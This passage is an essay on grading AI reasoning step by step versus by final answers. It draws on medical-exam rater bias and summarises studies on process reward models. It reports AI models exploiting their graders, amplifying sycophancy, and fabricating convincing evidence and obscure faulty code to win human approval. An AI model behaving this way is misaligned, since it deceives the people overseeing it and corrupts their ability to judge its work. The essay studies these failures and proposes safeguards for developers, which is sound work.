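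Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed systems built from separate parts, each with a job that people understand, and with as little hidden computation as possible. Grading the chain of thought that a single large network writes achieves only part of what they proposed, because the computation inside the network remains as opaque as before.

One reader who commented on the essay doubted that developers would keep each part's job fixed, because they would face constant pressure to tune the whole system to its final result. Stuhlmüller and Byun had conceded much of this, writing that such tuning can almost always improve any single measure and that it had beaten more structured systems in computer vision and language. Another reader thought that people don't know the right process for many tasks, and that prescribing one could limit a model's creativity. A third suggested spending scarce human effort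 on defining the outcome better.

Evidence from medicine gives some support to the worry about prescribing a reasoning process. When examiners used checklists of what a doctor ought to ask, experienced physicians scored lower than students.

### What the early experiments found

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school mathematics. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. Three of their models show the main pattern, and for each, a reward model helped pick the final answer from 96 attempts.

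| What the model trained on | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human-written solutions, then step judgements | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Uesato and colleagues emphasise the drop from 12.4% to 3.8%, but the step judgements may not have caused it. The model in the middle row did equally well by first imitating human solutions and then training on final answers. Imitating a worked solution is also a kind of process supervision, but it doesn't require anyone to grade a model's steps.

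The last column is also less certain than it looks. Two raters checked the solutions with a reference solution to consult. For the model in the first row, both raters found an error in 2.1% of solutions, and at least one did in 22.8%. That implies a kappa of about 0.05, close to chance agreement, even though the problems were meant for children. However, errors were rare, which tends to lower kappa, and the same calculation gives about 0.4 for another model in the study. The model trained on step judgements still did better than the one trained only on final answers under either count (0.5% and 7.1%).

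Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, got a clearer result with harder problems and the 800,000 step labels of PRM800K. They trained one reward model on step labels and another on final answers, then used each to select from many solutions written by the same language model. The reward model trained on step labels selected a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, it selected a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

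Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use the scores to train the language model that wrote these solutions. Their result shows that step labels help to choose among finished solutions, but not what happens when a model learns from its grader's scores.

### Why DeepSeek trained on final answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a reasoning model without step labels, largely by checking its final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 contest for high school students, compared with 39.2% for the company's earlier DeepSeek-V3. In a version trained without human-written solutions, words such as "wait" and "verify" became five to seven times as common over the course of training, although the answer checks did not reward their use.

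DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, and gave three reasons for dropping them:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Models may label steps poorly, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A model that trains against a process reward model inevitably learns to exploit it, and retraining the grader costs more computing and complicates the work.

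The developers added that their failure doesn't prove the approach can't work. They found process reward models good at ranking finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues had, but not worth the extra computing during training.

The difficulty of defining a step has a close parallel in the Dutch hospital records, where reviewers could name an unlimited number of faults.

DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence about medicine, however. Uesato and colleagues expected training on final answers to produce sound reasoning more effectively in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong. In the Dutch records, 83% of cases with faulty reasoning had no diagnostic error. A model rewarded only for correct diagnoses would receive full reward for most of the faulty reasoning in such cases.

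### Step labels computed from outcomes

Because expert labels are expensive, developers often compute step labels from final answers. A program takes a partial solution, has a model finish it several times, and counts how many attempts reach the right answer. If 6 of 8 attempts from step 3 succeed, step 3 scores 0.75. A cruder method marks the step as good if any attempt succeeds.

These labels have outcome bias built in. Using them is like marking down a trainee's sound history because the diagnosis was wrong. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman with double vision, bulging eyes and signs of an overactive thyroid. A model summarised her symptoms correctly and linked them to thyroid disease, but several steps later blamed the wrong mechanism for her eye problems. A medical expert accepted the two early steps, but their computed labels were 0.125 or less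 because almost none of the continuations reached the right answer.

Yun and colleagues instead had a large model judge each step using relevant guidelines and medical literature. They compared its labels with experts' labels for 180 steps. On questions that were hard for a small model, the document-based labels correlated with the experts' at 0.71, compared with 0.34 and 0.31 for the two types of computed labels. The gap was much smaller on easier questions (0.74 against 0.64 and 0.70). These steps came from only six questions. The judging model also had access to the correct answer, so its labels may still contain some outcome bias.

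A grader trained on the document-based labels helped with choosing answers but not with training. On questions from a medical licensing test, an 8-billion-parameter model was right 68.8% of the time on a single attempt and 74.9% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers. Weighting those answers by the grader's scores raised this to 78.2%. When Yun and colleagues trained the model on the solutions that the grader ranked highest, its average accuracy on a single attempt fell slightly, to 67.2%. This is weak evidence because it comes from one small model, but it matches DeepSeek's experience that step scores help more with choosing answers than with training.

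### Random mistakes and shared ones

Raters who rarely misjudge single steps can still misjudge most whole solutions. Suppose a rater has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each sound step, independently of the others. The rater then passes every step of a sound 20-step solution only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If three such raters label every step independently and the majority decides, the error rate per step falls to about 0.7% and the solution passes 86% of the time.

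For medical reasoning, 5% may be optimistic. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, planted errors in solutions to medical questions and asked models to find the faulty steps:

| Grader | Sound steps wrongly flagged | Faulty steps missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 26% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31% | 18% |
| Meditron3-8B, a small medical model | 4% | 90% |
| Grader trained by Wu and colleagues | 11% | 15% |

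If GPT-5.4's mistakes were independent from step to step, it would accept every step of a sound ten-step solution only about 5% of the time. The real figure may be higher, because the sound steps in this test came from solutions that also contained errors, and a reasonable step that builds on a mistake is hard to classify. The grader in the last row was trained on the same kind of planted errors, so it may do worse on errors that arise naturally. Newer models may do better.

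Random mistakes are less harmful in training than these figures suggest. Given enough labels, a process reward model learns how often raters would pass each kind of step. If raters pass 95% of sound steps and 20% of faulty ones, and their mistakes are random, the model learns to score sound steps near 0.95 and faulty ones near 0.20. Sound steps still score higher, so the reward still encourages them.

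Now suppose all the raters favor confidence, passing 97% of faulty steps that sound confident but only 90% of correct steps that express doubt. More labels will only make the reward model more consistent in scoring the confident mistakes higher, and a majority vote won't remove a bias that all the raters share.

The scoring rule can also turn random doubts about steps into a systematic preference for solutions with fewer steps. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. If every step gets 0.95, a solution with 5 steps scores 0.77 and an equally sound one with 20 steps scores 0.36. A model trained on this score could score higher by writing fewer steps or packing several into one. Yun and colleagues use the lowest step score instead, which would be 0.95 for both solutions.

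### Sorting the medical findings

For each bias found in medicine, a useful test is whether a reward model could predict it from the text. If so, training will teach the bias along with the raters' good judgement.

| What happens in medicine | Likely effect on step labels |
|---|---|
| Some examiners are consistently harsher than others | Noise, if developers assign solutions to raters at random |
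| A mark depends on the performance before it | Noise, if the order is random |
| Examiners interpret the same behaviour differently | Mostly noise, unless one interpretation dominates |
| Marks fall when a case ends badly | Shared bias, if raters see the correct answer |
| Checklists reward routine thoroughness | Shared bias, because all raters follow the same guide |
| A fluent performance raises marks for other skills | Shared bias, if most raters respond to fluency |

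Random assignment spreads a rater's harshness evenly over all kinds of steps. The rater is still harsh, but the reward model can't connect the harshness with anything in the text. If instead a harsh rater labelled all the heart cases and a lenient one all the skin cases, the reward model could learn that reasoning about hearts is usually bad.

Shuffling the order of solutions isn't enough to rule out contrast effects, because it doesn't change the overall mix. The PRM800K labellers mostly saw solutions with wrong answers. If they judged by comparison, as British doctors did after watching a run of poor trainees, they may all have become more lenient about borderline steps. Nobody seems to have tested this.

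Outcome bias pushes raters in the same direction no matter how developers assign the work. The PRM800K labellers and the raters in the study by Uesato and colleagues could see the correct answer, although this probably matters less in mathematics than it would in medicine.

The usual ways of cleaning up labels can make a shared bias harder to notice. Uesato and colleagues discarded the work of raters who often disagreed with others, along with problems that raters called ambiguous, which removed about 20% of their data. Discarding those raters' work removes careless labels, but it would also remove the labels of a careful rater who noticed errors the others missed.

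### How training magnifies a shared preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small bias in human judgements can grow. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare whole answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a language model trains to earn high rewards. In an idealised version, training changes the probability of each answer like this:

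new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the training. The formula applies to any habit that affects the reward. Suppose a model pads 10% of its answers with needless checks, and raters' liking for thoroughness earns a padded answer 0.5 more reward than an equally good plain one:

| Strength of training (β) | Share of answers with padding |
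|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 10% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 10 | 94% |

The preference stays the same in every row, and only the training gets stronger. If the model never padded its answers before training, the share of padded answers would stay at zero under the formula, because this kind of training only makes existing behaviour more or less common.

Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

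### Models that learned to convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people are misled by answers from models trained to satisfy human judges. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgement in three ways. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which, with 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 for each program.

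| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, from people's ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, from the public's general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, from passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate, but people approved their answers more often afterward. In the first row's experiment, raters ended up misjudging 58.5% of the answers, more than the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. The raters were not putting in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

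Their comments show that the trained models made up more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. The models' faulty programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused the problem.

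These were small models from 2023, and the raters had limited time. The raters also judged whole answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether step-by-step grading would have avoided the problem. It might help, because raters would have to examine the fabricated evidence separately. But the trained models had become better at the things that make a single step look sound.

More recent work finds a similar pattern when models do the grading. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on medical questions with a list of criteria for each answer, one with a weak grader and another with a stronger one. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 training steps, then lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. The model with the strong grader kept improving and reached 0.316. DeepSeek also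 saw the score from its helpfulness reward model rise while performance on programming problems fell.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

A model's written reasoning is in some ways easier to grade than a doctor's, because any number of raters can read and reread the same chain of thought. Developers can test a model on thousands of cases and repeat each one, so luck with a particular case matters far less than in a clinical exam with a dozen stations. They can also hide the correct answer from raters more easily than a hospital can hide how a patient fared.

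Programs can also check some steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a process reward model, which predicts whether a step is right, from a programmed check, which tests the step against a stated rule. A program could confirm that a model correctly multiplied a drug dose by a patient's weight, but it couldn't confirm in the same way that the drug was a sensible choice.

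But training adapts a model to its graders much more closely than coaching adapts a student to examiners. A candidate in PACES, the British physicians' exam, receives 14 marks. In one training run, DeepSeek scored more than 5 million of a model's answers (512 at each of over 10,000 steps) and adjusted the model in response. A coach may guess that examiners like a confident summary, but training can adapt a model to preferences that the graders don't know they have, including ones that no student would think to exploit.

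The medical figures can't show how much damage a bias will do in training. Dutch supervisors rated a trainee's reasoning about one point lower out of 10 when the patient did badly. The loss stays at about a point in an exam, but when a model is trained on such ratings, the effect depends on how hard the developers train it and whether it has some way to satisfy the raters' preference for good outcomes.

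Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument about gaming also needs a qualification. Uesato and colleagues explain that a model rewarded for each action separately gains nothing from manipulating later outcomes, such as a user's future satisfaction. This is an advantage of process supervision, but a model can still learn to win the grader's approval for each step without reasoning well.

### Rules for developers

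The safest use of step labels so far is to rank finished answers. For training, exact checks of the final answer have a better record than step labels where such checks exist. *VeriGate* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a check on the final answer controls when step scores count. This method can't help with open-ended clinical questions that have no answer key, where step labels would be most useful.

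Developers who train on step scores need an independent check on the results. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robots, recommends scoring the outputs twice, once with the grader used in training and once with a panel that the model never trained against. A model that has really improved should do well with both. The method fails if the panel shares the training grader's weaknesses. The raters in the study by Wen and colleagues had not scored the models during training, but the models still fooled them. The panel should include people with more time and better information than the original raters.

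An exact check is better still. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a task in which a program can determine exactly which reasons justify a decision. A small model is trained against deliberately weakened graders while the program also scores every output, so the researchers can see the graders' scores diverge from the program's. Medicine has no such program, but developers could use tasks like this to find which kinds of grader are easiest to exploit before using any grader on clinical cases.

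| Rule | Tested or inferred? |
|---|---|
| Train on an exact check of the answer where one exists | Tested in mathematics and programming |
| Use step scores to choose among finished answers | Tested in mathematics and on medical exam questions |
| Judge medical steps against guidelines instead of computing labels from final answers | Tested on a small scale |
| Rescore outputs with graders that the model never trained against | Tested as a way to detect the problem |
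| Assign solutions to raters at random and shuffle the order | Inferred from stringency and contrast effects in medical exams |
| Have raters label the steps before they see the correct answer | Inferred from experiments on outcome bias |
| Have several raters label a sample of the same steps, and report kappa with the counts | Inferred from agreement studies |
| Test raters with pairs of solutions that differ only in length or confidence | Inferred from experiments with matched performances |
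| Don't let the person who wrote a question label the answers | Inferred from a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues |

The reason for the last rule is that someone with a mistaken belief may write it into a question and also reward answers that agree with it. Separate labellers are less likely to share that mistake.

Raters who don't know the correct answer will miss some errors, so developers could record each rater's labels before revealing the answer, then record any changes. The original labels would be free of outcome bias, and the revised ones would catch more mistakes. Where the two differ, another expert could decide whether knowing the answer helped the rater find a real error or only made a sound step look bad.
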